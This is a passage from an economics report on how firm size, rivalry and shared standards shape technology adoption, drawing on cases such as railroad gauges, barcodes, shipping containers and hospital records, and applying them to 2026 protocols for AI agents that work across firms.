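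In a 1987 study, Hannan and McDowell found that a bank was more likely to install cash machines once its rivals had done so, and *Behind the Diffusion Curve* reports the same pattern. One would expect this if a concentrated market can also be competitive, with two or three banks watching each other closely. But the pattern doesn't prove that the banks were reacting to one another, because a fast-growing town might prompt all its banks to buy machines at about the same time.

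### Iron ore

The iron ore mines around the Great Lakes faced a sudden rise in competition while their technology hardly changed. *What Determines Productivity?* (Schmitz 2005) describes how these mines, most of them in Minnesota, had no foreign competitors for sales to the region's steelmakers for nearly a century. Ore is cheap and heavy, so transport costs kept foreign producers out. According to a 1994 estimate, shipping a ton from Brazil cost $24.35 to Chicago but only $6.50 to Europe. When steel production collapsed in Europe and on the American coasts in the early 1980s, the world price of ore fell so far that Brazilian producers could undercut the local mines in Chicago.

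Minnesota's output of iron ore pellets fell by about half between 1980 and 1982, and owners considered closing mines for good. Labour productivity, which had shown little trend in the 1970s, then more than doubled by 1987. In Canada, the industry's output per unit of materials rose by nearly 60% from its 1981 level.

Schmitz found that the gain in Minnesota came mostly from changes in how people worked. Before the crisis, machine operators could not do simple repairs on their own machines, and union rules divided repair workers into almost 30 job types, each with its own tasks. A machine could stand idle while the right person travelled to it. After the unions and managers relaxed these rules, repair staff at Minnesota's largest mine fell from about half of all employees to a quarter. Other explanations accounted for little of the gain. The closure of weak mines never contributed more than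 7%, workers' measured skills barely rose, there was no major new technology, and investment relative to output was at a record low.

A regional comparison supports the link to competition. Steel production fell by about a third around the Atlantic and very little around the Pacific. Galdón-Sánchez and Schmitz (2002), in *Competitive Pressure and Labor Productivity*, found that most Atlantic ore producers doubled their labour productivity, while Pacific producers gained little. Other forces could also change old work practices. At Robe River in Australia, which was not in crisis, new owners imposed new work rules in 1986 despite resistance from the union and the regional government, and labour productivity tripled in about five years.

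Counting firms would not have revealed this change in competition. Minnesota had eight pellet mines in 1980, and most were still running a decade later. They had long been nominal rivals, but a new local mine would have faced the same union and town taxes, so it could have done little to undercut them. Greenwood and Weiss (2013), in *Mining Surplus*, model the old arrangement as owners and unions sharing the industry's surplus profits. Schmitz doubts that workers wanted the idle time for its own sake, because idle machines wasted money that everyone could have shared. He suggests that the groups could not agree on how to divide the gains, or did not trust one another to honour a deal.

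Because the mines did not adopt a new technology, their experience is more relevant to how extensively firms will use AI than to how soon they will start. An agent that can prepare a customer's order, check stock and schedule delivery saves little if three departments must each approve its work, and the people who could change that may disagree about who gains. The iron ore industry's experience suggests that companies can forgo such savings for decades until a competitor threatens their survival. The threat has to be severe. American steelmakers were also in trouble in the 1980s but expected their industry to survive in some form. Their labour productivity rose by 63%, compared with 103% in iron ore, even though their technology was improving faster.

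### What firms do when they learn that rivals use AI

In *Innovation without borders?*, Baumann, Cullen and colleagues test whether rivalry affects firms' plans for AI. They surveyed 3,316 firms in twelve euro-area countries in the last quarter of 2025. They asked each firm what share of similar firms had invested in AI, then told a randomly chosen half the real figures. On average, firms' estimates for domestic competitors were 14 percentage points too low. Firms given the real figures planned to devote 10.1% of their investment over the next year to AI, compared with 8.3% for the others. The planned share rose by 0.57 points for each additional percentage point of domestic competitors that a firm expected to invest in AI. News about foreign competitors had no significant effect.

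A firm might respond this way because it fears losing customers, or because it takes its competitors' choices as evidence that AI works. Baumann and colleagues found a stronger response in less concentrated markets, which suggests the response comes from fear of losing customers. But they measured plans, which firms may not carry out.

A similar experiment in Italy gives less support to that interpretation. In *The Innovation Race*, Cullen, Faia and colleagues (2025) told half of about 3,000 firms how many of their competitors used advanced technologies. This information raised the share planning to use robots by 6.7 percentage points but had no significant effect on plans for AI, although the experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. The response was, if anything, larger in concentrated markets, but the estimates were too imprecise to be strong evidence. Cullen and colleagues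 suggest that firms may react cautiously to news about AI because many are still experimenting with it.

The economist Manuel Menkhoff gave a random selection of German firms information about AI and followed them over time. Firms already using AI cut their prices when they learned how many competitors used it too. This bears on the assumption in the switchover example, because some companies pass their savings from AI on to customers once they realise that their advantage has gone.

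### Which industries have size, rivalry, both or neither

Sorting industries by size and competition is partly guesswork, because competition varies by town and among a company's products. A rough sorting still shows where the two forces work together and where they conflict.

| | Strong rivalry | Weak rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| Large firms | Airlines, supermarket chains, carmakers facing imports | Major freight railroads, electricity networks, a hospital chain that dominates its region |
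| Small firms | Restaurants, truckers hauling general freight, online shops | Dental practices, vets and funeral homes in small towns |

Airlines and supermarket chains can spread the cost of connecting an AI agent over very large volumes of work, and they lose customers quickly if their costs are higher than a rival's. If competition and scale both matter, AI should do a large share of the office work in these industries before it does so elsewhere. A small-town vet has less incentive to adopt, because the fixed cost is high relative to the practice's revenue and it is unlikely to lose customers by continuing to book appointments by telephone.

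The other two groups are harder to predict. A major railroad can easily afford agents but may have little reason to reorganize around them. Schmitz noted in 2005 that the largest American railroads had barely loosened their restrictive work rules even after deregulation, which he took as a sign that competition had not increased much. Truckers and online shops have strong reasons to cut costs, but many are too small to afford more than a subscription. They would probably adopt quickly once a vendor makes connection cheap, but cheaper connections would do little to speed adoption at the railroad.

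Without competitive pressure, being large does not seem to be enough for a company to use AI deeply. Among the very large American companies in the S&P 500, deep adoption of AI had reached only 5.7% by 2025, up from 1% in 2022.

### How AI adoption changes the market

Adoption also changes the structure of the industry. Hannan and McDowell (1990), in *The Impact of Technology Adoption on Market Structure*, found that banks won some customers from competitors by installing cash machines. Local concentration rose where large banks had adopted them and tended to fall where small banks had.

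Firooz, Leduc and Liu's *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?* (2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, presents a model in which market concentration rises and then falls as AI gets cheaper. Firms differ in productivity and must pay a fixed cost before they can use AI, so the largest firms adopt first. When the price of AI falls, those firms use more of it, lower their costs and gain market share. The lower price also persuades some smaller firms to adopt AI, and they win some of that share back. The large firms' gains are the stronger effect until about 15% of firms have adopted, after which the smaller firms' gains are stronger and concentration falls.

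Firooz and colleagues compared the model with data on publicly listed American companies, measuring an industry's use of AI by the share of its job advertisements that asked for AI skills. Between 2010 and 2018, the leading firm's share of sales rose about 8 percentage points more in industries where AI's share of job advertisements grew one standard deviation faster. Between 2019 and 2025, the difference was about a tenth of a point, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The weaker relationship fits the model, but other changes since 2019 could also have caused it, and counting job advertisements misses firms that rent a finished AI product without hiring specialists.

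Firooz and colleagues expect concentration to fall from here, since about 18% of American firms used AI at the turn of 2026. That forecast is fragile because their simulated economy, with 15.2% of firms using AI, is almost exactly at the point where concentration stops rising and starts to fall. The forecast also depends on what counts as use. Nearly 70% of the firms surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used AI, most of them lightly. If the relevant threshold is 15% of firms with an agent working inside their own systems, many industries may still be in the phase in which the largest firms pull ahead. The model also compares settled states of the economy and leaves out the years of transition, when a large firm's head start might matter most.

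Less concentration would not necessarily mean lower margins. In the model, cheaper AI raises the average markup, the ratio of price to the cost of producing one more unit, because adopters' costs fall by more than their prices. In the data, markups grew faster in both periods in industries where AI job advertisements grew faster. The OECD's *Competition in the age of AI* (2026) found no significant rise in market power among firms that used non-generative AI, and identified opportunities for smaller firms in generative AI. Firms that patent AI inventions, by contrast, tended to have faster-growing markups.

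These shifts can shorten the deployment lag without any further adoption. In the earlier invoice example, ten large firms did half of an industry's work and were the only ones to adopt. If their lower costs let them take another 10% of the market, firms with AI would do 60% of the work, even though the other 990 firms still had none. New firms that start out with AI and displace older ones would have the same effect.

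## Shared standards and the problem of moving together

The adoption rule assumes that a firm's saving doesn't depend on what other firms adopt, but for some technologies it does. Suppose a freight broker is considering an AI agent that books delivery slots at warehouses. The agent saves time only at warehouses whose software can accept its bookings, and someone still has to telephone the others. If few warehouses have such software, the broker may sensibly wait, and the warehouses may wait too because few brokers have agents.

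A technology has a network effect when it becomes more valuable to each user as others adopt it. This effect often depends on a standard, a shared specification that lets different firms' products or systems work together. Two railroads, for example, gain from each other's track only if the same trains can run on both. Because each firm's gain from switching standards depends on others switching too, an industry can stay with an old standard even when every firm would gain if all switched. Economists call this excess inertia.

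### Ten firms and one new format

Suppose ten firms that trade with one another could each switch from emailed orders to a shared digital format. Switching costs a firm $5,000 a year, and the firm gains $1,000 a year for every other firm that has switched. If all ten switch, each gains $9,000 a year and ends up $4,000 better off. The first firm to switch pays $5,000 a year and gains nothing until others follow.

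| Firms that have already switched | Net gain to the next firm |
|---|---|
| 0 | −5 |
| 3 | −2 |
| 5 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 |
| 9 | 4 |

If each firm looks only at what the others have done so far, none switches. But once six have switched, the seventh gains 1 by joining them, and the rest follow. With the same firms, costs and technology, either none or all ten may end up switching.

A lower price does not get the first firm to switch. If switching cost 3 instead of 5, that firm would still lose 3, although the rest would follow after four firms had switched instead of six. Early adopters of hybrid corn did not face such a loss, because a farmer's yield rose whatever his neighbours planted.

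Common ownership can remove the problem. If one company owned seven of the ten firms, each of the seven would gain 6 from the other six, so the company would switch them all without waiting for the other three. A company that owned only five would lose 1 on each by switching alone, so it would need an agreement with another owner. An outsider could also start the switch by paying the first firm 5, the second 4, the third 3, the fourth 2 and the fifth 1. The sixth would break even and the rest would gain, so a subsidy of about 15 would lead to a switch worth 40 to the ten firms.

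### Why willing firms still wait

Firms can also look ahead, and Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner showed in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985) that this can be enough to prevent excess inertia. Suppose the ten firms decide in turn, and each knows what the others stand to gain. The tenth firm will switch if the other nine have. The ninth knows this, so it will switch if the first eight have. The same reasoning applies to each earlier firm, so the first can switch, confident that the rest will follow.

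The reasoning fails when firms do not know each other's preferences. The first firm may suspect that some of the others like the old format or have higher switching costs than it does. If it expects either all nine to follow or none, it gains on average only if the chance that they follow exceeds five in nine, or about 56%. Several firms can each be willing to switch once others have, yet unwilling to go first. Farrell and Saloner found that talking removes this inertia when the firms' interests coincide. When interests differ, talking can make it worse, because a firm that dislikes the change can say so and discourage others from switching, when their switch would have left it little choice but to follow.

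Firms may also agree that they need a common standard but disagree about which one. Suppose each of two firms would earn $10 million if both used its design, $8 million if both used its rival's, and nothing if they used different designs. In a market, either firm can commit to its own design and hope that the other follows, but if both commit at once, their designs are incompatible. In a committee, they negotiate before either commits, but each has a reason to hold out for the extra $2 million.

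Farrell and Saloner (1988), in *Coordination through Committees and Markets*, used a simple model to compare setting standards by committee with leaving them to the market. The committee was slower but more likely to reach a common standard, and it produced a better result overall even after they counted the value of speed. A mixed system, in which firms negotiate but may also commit on their own, did better still. One likely reason is that a firm gains less by stalling if its rival can end the talks at any moment by going ahead.

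### A cartel narrows the southern railroads

American railroads are an unusually clear case of a whole region moving together. The earliest lines served local needs, and each railroad's chief engineer chose the gauge, the distance between the rails. Gross (2019), in *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility*, counts nine regions with different predominant gauges during the Civil War. In the 1850s, each change of gauge delayed a shipment by a full day while workers moved the freight between cars. Later, workers used steam hoists to lift each car and swap its wheels, but the mismatched cars ran slowly and damaged the track. By the early 1880s, most of the country had settled on 4 feet 8.5 inches, while about 70% of the track in the South was still 5 feet wide.

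A southern railroad had little reason to convert alone. A railroad on the region's northern border would mostly have moved the break in gauge from the northern end of its line to the southern end. A railroad in the interior would have added a second break, between itself and its neighbours. In Gross's model, the connecting railroads therefore either all convert or none do, as in the ten-firm game.

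Most of the region's railroads belonged to the Southern Railway and Steamship Association, a cartel that had fixed freight rates since 1875. At their annual convention in July 1885, its members decided to convert, and the following February they set the date. Trains stopped on the evening of May 30, 1886. Over about 36 hours, workers moved one rail three inches inward along 13,000 miles of track. The new gauge was 4 feet 9 inches, close enough to the standard for the same trains to run on both. The share of southern track that matched the rest of the country rose from 29% in 1885 to 92% in 1887.

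Gross puts the cost of the conversion at $1.2 million or more. The Louisville & Nashville, the largest railroad in the South, spent the equivalent of 37% of its net income for the year. A smaller railroad spent about 1.6 times the direct annual cost of its breaks in gauge, so the conversion would have paid for itself in under two years.

Gross argues that the cartel helped by giving the railroads a place to agree on a conversion date and by keeping rates high enough for them to recover what they spent. If the railroads had competed freely, they would have passed the savings on to shippers and had nothing left to cover the conversion.

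Shippers did not get those savings. Gross compared rail and steamship traffic on 52 routes into the South because steamships bypassed the breaks in gauge. On the shortest route, about 500 miles, he estimates that rail traffic rose by 50% and steamship traffic fell by 30%. The effect shrank with distance and disappeared at around 700 to 750 miles, because a fixed delay matters less on a long trip. Freight rates barely changed, and total shipments were also nearly flat through 1890. By the end of June 1886, the Louisville & Nashville's shares had risen 17 percentage points more than the wider market would have predicted.

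The cartel may only have made the change happen sooner. Railroads in three other gauge regions had already converted, and two railroads outside the cartel, the Illinois Central and the Mobile & Ohio, converted their southern lines in 1881 and 1885. Each may have directly served markets large enough to make converting alone profitable. Gross accepts that the rest of the South might have followed eventually, though perhaps later or more slowly.

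### Barcodes and the stores that could read them

A cartel of connected railroads could convert almost everyone at once, but the American grocery industry had to persuade thousands of manufacturers to print a code and thousands of stores to buy scanners. Manufacturers had no reason to redesign their labels until stores had scanners, and stores had little reason to buy scanners until most products carried codes. *Upstream, Downstream* (Basker and Simcoe, 2020) traces how the industry solved this problem.

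The project began in 1969 without government oversight. Retailers expected to get most of the benefit, but manufacturers took part anyway, partly because they feared that each big grocery chain would otherwise demand its own symbol. Six trade associations representing both sides set up a committee. According to Brown's *A History of the Bar Code*, the committee worked for two years and announced the Universal Product Code in April 1973. A store in Troy, Ohio, scanned the first product in June 1974.

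Even with the standard in place, stores were slow to buy scanners. The council that ran the system believed it needed codes on 75% of grocery labels and scanners in 8,000 supermarkets. By mid-1975, half of supermarket items by volume carried codes, but only 30 stores were scanning them. A year later, 4,412 manufacturers had registered, but there were only 78 scanner installations. *Business Week* ran an article headed "The Supermarket Scanner That Failed". By 1980, more than 90% of grocery products had barcodes, yet in 1984 only about 8% of grocery stores had scanners.

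Excess inertia explains the early years of barcode adoption better than the later ones. Once nearly every product had a barcode, a store no longer had to worry that manufacturers would fail to follow. But it still had to pay for the equipment, which cost about $300,000 for a supermarket with several checkouts in 1982. A manufacturer, by contrast, could register all its products for between a few hundred dollars and a little over $10,000, depending on its revenue. Much of the delay after 1980 therefore seems to come from the fixed cost of adoption, which a shared standard does not remove.

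Outside groceries, large buyers drove much of the barcode's adoption. Kmart required its clothing suppliers to put a barcode on every item from 1983, and Walmart did so from 1987. A supplier facing such a requirement no longer had to guess what other suppliers would do, because its own sales depended on complying. New registrations clustered in 1983, around the time general-merchandise suppliers adopted the barcode.

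Basker and Simcoe tested for network effects by following about 779,000 manufacturing firms from 1975 to 1992. They had no full record of which stores had scanners, so they counted how many manufacturers in *other* industries that sold through the same kinds of store had registered for barcodes. A one-standard-deviation increase in that number roughly doubled a firm's chance of registering in a given year, from 0.34% to 0.67%. The effect was about 30% smaller when they allowed for lasting differences between industries. Registrations by nearby firms had no effect, so firms were probably not just copying their neighbours.

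Large manufacturers registered first. By 1992, nearly a tenth of manufacturers in the top quarter by revenue had registered, compared with less than 2% of those in the bottom half. In food manufacturing, registered firms made up only 5% of firms in 1975 but already employed about 60% of workers, so a count of firms would have badly understated how much of the industry's output carried the code.

The rewards of the barcode were large but came late and unevenly. Advisers to the grocery committee had projected savings of more than $40 million by the mid-1970s, but the industry did not achieve them. Brown cites a 1999 Price Waterhouse Coopers estimate of $17 billion a year. Retailers gained more than manufacturers and sold sales data back to them. Manufacturers' employment grew by about 10% in the year they registered and another 10% over the next two, but Basker and Simcoe think this was partly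 because the firms that registered were expanding anyway and partly because they took business from rivals without barcodes.

### Containers and the price of agreement

Shipping companies had to agree on a standard container after many of them had already built different ones. Malcom McLean, a former trucking company owner, sent the first modern container ship from Newark to Houston in 1956 with 33-foot containers. Matson, which sailed between California and Hawaii, used 24-foot boxes, and an Australian ship launched in the 1960s used boxes of 16 feet 8 inches. The historian Marc Levinson describes the confusion in the Australian National Maritime Museum's *Setting the standard* (2018). Each size suited its owner's customers, and some companies wanted their containers to be incompatible with those of their competitors. The New York Central Railroad offered its own containers so that its customers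 could not easily send freight by the competing Pennsylvania Railroad.

The US Navy feared having to supply troops using incompatible ships and boxes, so in 1958 it pressed transport companies to start talks on a standard. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) soon took up the work. Engineers met for years to discuss details such as the thickness of end walls, which mattered to the railroads but not to the shipping lines. Several lines proposed their own corner fittings, the parts that cranes grip. Levinson (2017), in *The Now-Ubiquitous Shipping Container Was an Idea Before Its Time*, reports that the negotiators finally turned to McLean, whom they had left out of the talks, and that he let the whole industry use his company's patents for free.

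Negotiations over container sizes had ended by 1966, and boxes 20 or 40 feet long became the standard for international trade. Rua (2014), in *Diffusion of Containerization*, dates the standard's formal approval to 1967. Until the mid-1960s, only the United States and Australia had used containers, and only for domestic trade. Within five years of approval, most of Western Europe had built container ports. By 1983, almost 90% of countries had at least one. Containers took 20 years to reach half of the world's countries, compared with 35 for trucks and 79 for freight railways.

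Most countries adopted container shipping only when more than 60% of their trading partners, weighted by trade, already had container ports. This pattern fits the ten-firm game, in which firms follow once enough others have moved, but it is weak evidence by itself, because any technology that spreads quickly will have many users by the time most countries adopt it. Better evidence comes from poorer countries such as Colombia, Nigeria and the Philippines, which adopted before 1971 and traded heavily with the United States and other early adopters.

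Countries built container ports far faster than exporters moved their cargo into containers, and Rua attributes this to costs that each exporting firm had to bear. Container use accelerated in the late 1970s as leasing companies spread, and later as services appeared that let several small shippers share a container. A large buyer also helped. In 1967, McLean won a Defense Department contract to supply American troops in Vietnam. The contract paid for the round trip, so his ships could stop in Japan on the way back and carry televisions and stereos to the United States at little extra cost.

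Much of the harm from the change fell on dockworkers, whose unions struck repeatedly on both coasts before employers agreed in the early 1960s to compensate workers who lost their jobs. The benefit to shippers is less clear. Rua cites research by David Hummels that found shipping costs did not fall between 1952 and the mid-1980s, partly because fuel became so expensive, although container traffic grew by 8% to 10% a year.

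### What commercial stakes do to a committee

The container talks were slow partly because the companies had financial stakes in particular designs. In *Standard Setting Committees*, Simcoe (2012) measured how much such interests slow a committee. He studied the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a voluntary body that writes many of the internet's technical specifications. Its early members were mostly academic and government researchers. Companies joined in large numbers during the 1990s, and the private sector's share of participants rose from about half in 1993 to more than 80% by 2001.

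IETF working groups publish both standards and nonbinding documents. The IETF endorses the standards, and developers must follow them exactly to comply. The nonbinding documents offer information or experimental ideas. Both go through the same working groups and review, so a slow chairman or a difficult technology should delay both, but a fight over whose design wins should delay only the standards. Simcoe used the nonbinding documents as a comparison group for drafts submitted between 1993 and 2003.

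Working groups took an average of 774 days to agree on a standard and 595 days on other published documents. Simcoe measured the commercial interest in each group by the share of email addresses on its mailing list that belonged to companies, which he called the "suit-to-beard" ratio. Each additional percentage point added 7.8 more days to standards than to the other documents. Private-sector participation rose by about 30 points during the 1990s, which implies roughly eight extra months for a typical standard. The delays were larger for standards closer to users' applications, where companies were innovating fastest.

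Authors can move a contested draft out of the standards process, which would hide some of the worst conflicts from Simcoe's study. He partly dealt with this by counting words such as "must" and "shall" in each first draft, which indicate whether its authors originally meant it to be binding. He also found that drafts by academic and non-profit authors took three to six months longer, perhaps because these authors were less able or willing to make concessions.

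Some delay is useful in Simcoe's model because designs improve while the committee waits. The wait becomes too long only when members care whose design wins and the winner cannot easily compensate the losers. McLean's free patents were a concession that helped end a deadlock. Direct payments would often be simpler, but standards bodies tend to avoid them, partly for fear of antitrust lawsuits. *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) shows that a neutral party who breaks deadlocks can improve on such bargaining even without knowing which design is better.

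### Hospitals that bought records but did not share them

In US hospitals, a public payer solved only part of the problem. The 2009 HITECH law paid hospitals to adopt electronic health records. The American Hospital Association (2017) puts the program's cost for hospitals and other providers at $27 billion. About $21 billion of that went to acute care hospitals, according to Health Data Management's *HITECH proves pivotal to hospital EHR adoption*.

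Hospitals responded quickly. The University of Michigan's *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017) describes a study by Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha that compared 4,268 hospitals that qualified for the money with 851 that did not. The share of qualifying hospitals with electronic records rose by 3.2 percentage points a year before the payments began and by 14.2 points a year afterward. Among the others, the yearly increase went from 0.1 to 3.3 points. If the qualifying hospitals would otherwise have sped up as much as the others did, the subsidy added nearly 8 points a year. The comparison is imperfect because most of the hospitals that did not qualify were of other kinds, such as psychiatric and rehabilitation hospitals.

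Sharing the records took much longer. Since 2014, a federal health IT office has tracked whether hospitals can find, send and receive patients' records electronically and integrate them into their own systems. *US Hospitals Make Strides in Interoperability, But Challenges Remain for Physicians* (Pennic, 2024) reports that 23% of hospitals did all four in 2014 and 70% in 2023, but the 70% includes hospitals that did so only sometimes. Fierce Healthcare's *Hospital interoperability push moving from adoption to 'routine' use, ONC says* reports that 43% did all four routinely, and that only 42% of hospitals said their clinicians used outside records when treating patients.

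A hospital's records system improves its own work, so a payment can make the system worth buying even if no other hospital has one. Exchanging records also depends on the recipient. HealthLeaders lists obstacles that hospitals reported, including partners with no system to receive the data, trouble matching patients between systems, and different vendors' platforms. Hospitals may also have had a motive like the New York Central's, since patients can more easily go to a competitor when their records are easy to transfer.

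Common ownership seems to help. Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospital interoperability by the numbers* reports that 53% of hospitals that belonged to a larger system routinely did all four kinds of exchange, compared with 22% of independent hospitals. The gap between large and small hospitals was about half as wide, 53% against 38%. The ten-firm game would predict this pattern if a hospital chain can order its members to connect. But hospitals in chains also tend to have more money and technical staff, and they can exchange records with their sister hospitals without being any better connected to hospitals outside the chain.

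### What shortened the delay, and who paid

In each case, the time needed to agree differed from the time needed for use to spread.

| Case | Time to agree | Spread afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Southern railroads | 7 months from decision to fixed date | Nearly all track, four months later |
| Grocery barcodes | About 4 years (1969 to 1973) | Scanners in about 8% of grocery stores after 11 years |
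| Shipping containers | About 8 years (1958 to 1966) | Ports in almost 90% of countries after 17 years |
| Hospital records | No single moment of agreement | 70% of hospitals exchanging records at least sometimes, 14 years after the subsidy law |

The cartel was by far the fastest. It could hold its members to a joint decision, which spared each of them the risk of moving alone. It also had an easier task than the other groups, because the rest of the country had already settled the design and only the date was left to decide. This speed came at the expense of shippers and steamship lines. The Sherman Act outlawed such arrangements in 1890, so competitors today would need another way to make binding promises to one another.

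A dominant buyer can penalize suppliers that wait to adopt a standard. Clothing manufacturers had reason to adopt barcodes even if they doubted that others would, because they risked losing Kmart's and Walmart's business. The cost fell largely on suppliers, who had to change their labels whether or not they benefited. A buyer this powerful can also impose a system that only it uses, which is what grocery manufacturers had feared. In shipping, the Defense Department bore the cost itself, through a contract that guaranteed McLean enough business to cover the costs of a route that other companies thought would fail.

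In the ten-firm game, a subsidy of 15 is enough because each firm's switch helps the next. HITECH mainly rewarded hospitals for installing and using electronic records, but an additional hospital with an incompatible system did little to help its neighbours. The payments quickly led to widespread adoption, but much of the benefit of exchanging records came later. Tying payments more closely to successful exchange might have brought that benefit sooner, although it would also have made each hospital's income depend on partners it did not control.

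Neutral standards bodies cost little money but are slow. The barcode committee took about two years, the container negotiators took most of a decade, and even a routine internet standard took about two years in the 1990s. Part of the difference may come from how much each group had already invested. Grocers and manufacturers agreed on a code before anyone had put codes on millions of products, whereas shipping lines already owned boxes, cranes and ships of different sizes. If that explanation is right, an industry can agree on a standard more easily early on, when it also knows least about what the standard should do.

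### How far four cases can be trusted

All four industries eventually adopted a shared system, which is one reason historians and economists have written about them. Industries that never agreed on one leave fewer records and attract less interest. These four cases therefore cannot show how often excess inertia is permanent or how long it usually lasts.

The comparisons within each case are more useful than the cases as a group. Basker and Simcoe compared manufacturers whose retailers were adopting at different speeds, Adler-Milstein and Jha compared hospitals inside and outside a subsidy program, and Simcoe compared binding and non-binding documents from the same committees. Together, these comparisons make it likely that firms respond to what others adopt, that payments speed adoption, and that commercial conflict slows agreement. Gross's traffic data show how the common gauge affected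 trade, but not whether the South needed a cartel to get one.

None of this research measures how the delay changes as an industry splits into more firms, as the claim about fragmentation requires. The railroads were fewer than the grocery manufacturers and moved faster, but they also had a settled design and a cartel. The comparison between chain and independent hospitals comes closest to a direct test, but it does not control for wealth and staff. The cases are most safely used to ask whether a firm would gain from a particular use of AI if it adopted it alone. A company would gain from an agent that drafts its internal reports even if no other company used one. The gain from the freight broker's agent depends on how many warehouses can take its bookings, and a better agent would help only if it could also deal with the warehouses that cannot.

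## Standards and permissions for AI agents that work across firms

An AI agent that works inside one company needs only that company's permission, but one that books a warehouse slot or buys a part from a supplier also depends on a second firm. That firm's systems must be able to read the agent's messages, and its managers must be willing to accept them. Since 2024, technology companies have written several protocols for such exchanges, which set the form and order of the messages that programs send each other. The protocols have spread quickly among software developers, but firms have made less progress in deciding who may send an agent where and who pays when it makes a mistake.

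### One order, step by step

A pump manufacturer that is running low on bearings might use an agent to buy 1,000 more from a supplier. The two firms would have to share something at each step of the purchase.

| Step | What the firms must share | Main protocols | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a supplier | A standard description of what the supplier's agent can do, and its address | Agent2Agent | A common directory |
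| Prove whom the agent acts for | A way to check who authorized it, and within what limits | Agent2Agent's signed cards; identity standards in development | Whether the supplier accepts agents at all |
| Read the catalogue | A way to use the supplier's search and stock tools | Model Context Protocol | What each data field means |
| Agree terms | A way to exchange offers and follow the task | Agent2Agent | Which contract applies |
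| Pay | Proof of consent and a method of payment | Agent Payments Protocol, x402 and rivals | Credit and refunds |
| Settle a dispute | Records that both firms accept | The payment protocols' record of consent | Who bears the loss |

### Using another firm's tools

The AI company Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 to standardize how agents use outside tools and data. A supplier, for example, can run an MCP server, a program that lists tools such as "search the catalogue" and the inputs each one needs. A manufacturer's agent sends the server a tool's name and inputs, such as a bearing size, and the server returns the result. If the supplier needs a decision partway through, such as whether a split delivery is acceptable, the server returns questions and the agent repeats its request with the answers.

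Since July 2026, each request has also carried the protocol version and the name of the calling program, so any copy of the supplier's server can answer it without a record of earlier messages. This makes a busy server simpler to run. But the supplier cannot tell from a program's name who approved the purchase. In notes on the July version, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported that implementers spend most of their integration time on authorization. A manufacturer with 40 suppliers still needs permission from each, and someone at each supplier has to decide whether the agent may only look up prices or may also place orders.

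Monthly downloads of MCP's main software kits reached nearly half a billion by July 2026, up from 97 million in December 2025, when Model Context Protocol's *MCP Joins Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) counted 10,000 active servers. These figures are a poor guide to how many firms use MCP. Automated systems download the same kit repeatedly, and even if a different company owned each of the 10,000 servers, those companies would make up a tiny part of the economy.

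The July version of MCP was incompatible with parts of the old one, yet cloud providers and tool vendors released working support within days, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *The Ecosystem Responds to Stateless MCP*. This suggests that the software industry can change quickly. Features that the project retires will keep working for at least a year. A supplier that maintains its own server must still pay for upgrades, which adds to its fixed costs.

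### Passing work between agents

Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, is for suppliers that have their own agents. A supplier publishes an agent card, a structured description of what its agent can do and how to reach it. The manufacturer's agent reads the card and sends a task, such as a request for a quote on 1,000 bearings. The supplier's agent returns the answer without exposing its internal memory, so the supplier doesn't have to reveal how it sets its prices. Version 1.0, released in March 2026, added signed cards, which let the manufacturer check that a card is genuine.

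Before the A2A protocol, engineers had to write separate code for each pair of agents built on different software, and do it again for each new vendor, according to Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). If 50 manufacturers each buy from the same 200 suppliers, they need 10,000 connections. With a shared protocol, each firm builds one connection, for a total of 250. The saving is largest where there are many firms on both sides, so a working protocol should help fragmented industries most.

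More than 150 organizations support A2A, up from about 50 in April 2025, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026). They include Microsoft, Salesforce and SAP, which can build the protocol into products that their customers already own. But declaring support for the protocol is easier than using it, and the announcement gives no count of the tasks that agents pass between separate companies. In one of the more concrete examples, Huawei uses A2A to let its phone assistant, Celia, hand tasks to agents inside other companies' apps. Tencent's WeChat is among the first big apps to connect.

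The protocols standardize the form of messages much more than their meaning. Luca Muscariello, a Cisco engineer quoted by the Linux Foundation, calls A2A the "syntactic layer" and expects richer semantics to come later. Two agents can exchange valid messages and still get an order wrong, because "10" might mean ten bearings or ten boxes of them, and a "delivery date" might be the day the goods leave the supplier or the day they arrive.

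Differences in how firms define terms should be a smaller problem for agents than for older software, because an agent can read the supplier's terms or ask what a field means. For a large order, though, both firms will probably want the definitions in writing, and someone has to negotiate them.

### Proof of authority

Login systems generally assume that the user is a person. The FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry group behind passkeys, which replace passwords, warns that people may have to give agents their passwords, and that businesses have no reliable common way to check who authorized an agent's action and what limits they set.

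Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) addresses this by letting a user authorize a purchase in advance. The manufacturer's buyer could approve up to 1,000 bearings at no more than $4 each before Friday, and the agent could then pay without the buyer being present. Google added support for these unattended payments in April 2026 (Nawrocki, 2026, *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*). Mastercard worked with Google to develop Verifiable Intent, a companion framework that gives the parties to a payment a shared record of what the user approved.

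Both companies contributed their work to the FIDO Alliance that month. Mastercard and Visa chair the group that is turning it into payment specifications. A second group, on how agents prove their identity, has chairs from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI and vice-chairs from Amazon, Google and Okta. Both groups had only just begun work in April, so a supplier that wants a finished official standard has to wait.

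Other companies are building payment into web requests. With x402, a protocol created by the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, an agent can request data from a website and pay for it in the same exchange. That could suit a supplier who wants to charge a few cents for each search of a technical database. Forty organizations had joined the x402 Foundation by its operational launch, according to the Linux Foundation, which hosts it. Unchained's *x402 Foundation Joins Linux Foundation With Backing From Google, Microsoft and Amazon* describes a direct rival, the Machine Payments Protocol, which the payments company Stripe co-created and which OpenAI, Anthropic and Visa back. Stripe and Visa support both protocols. A small supplier that can afford to support only one has a reason to wait until it is clear which will win.

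### Why checkout is harder to standardize than tools

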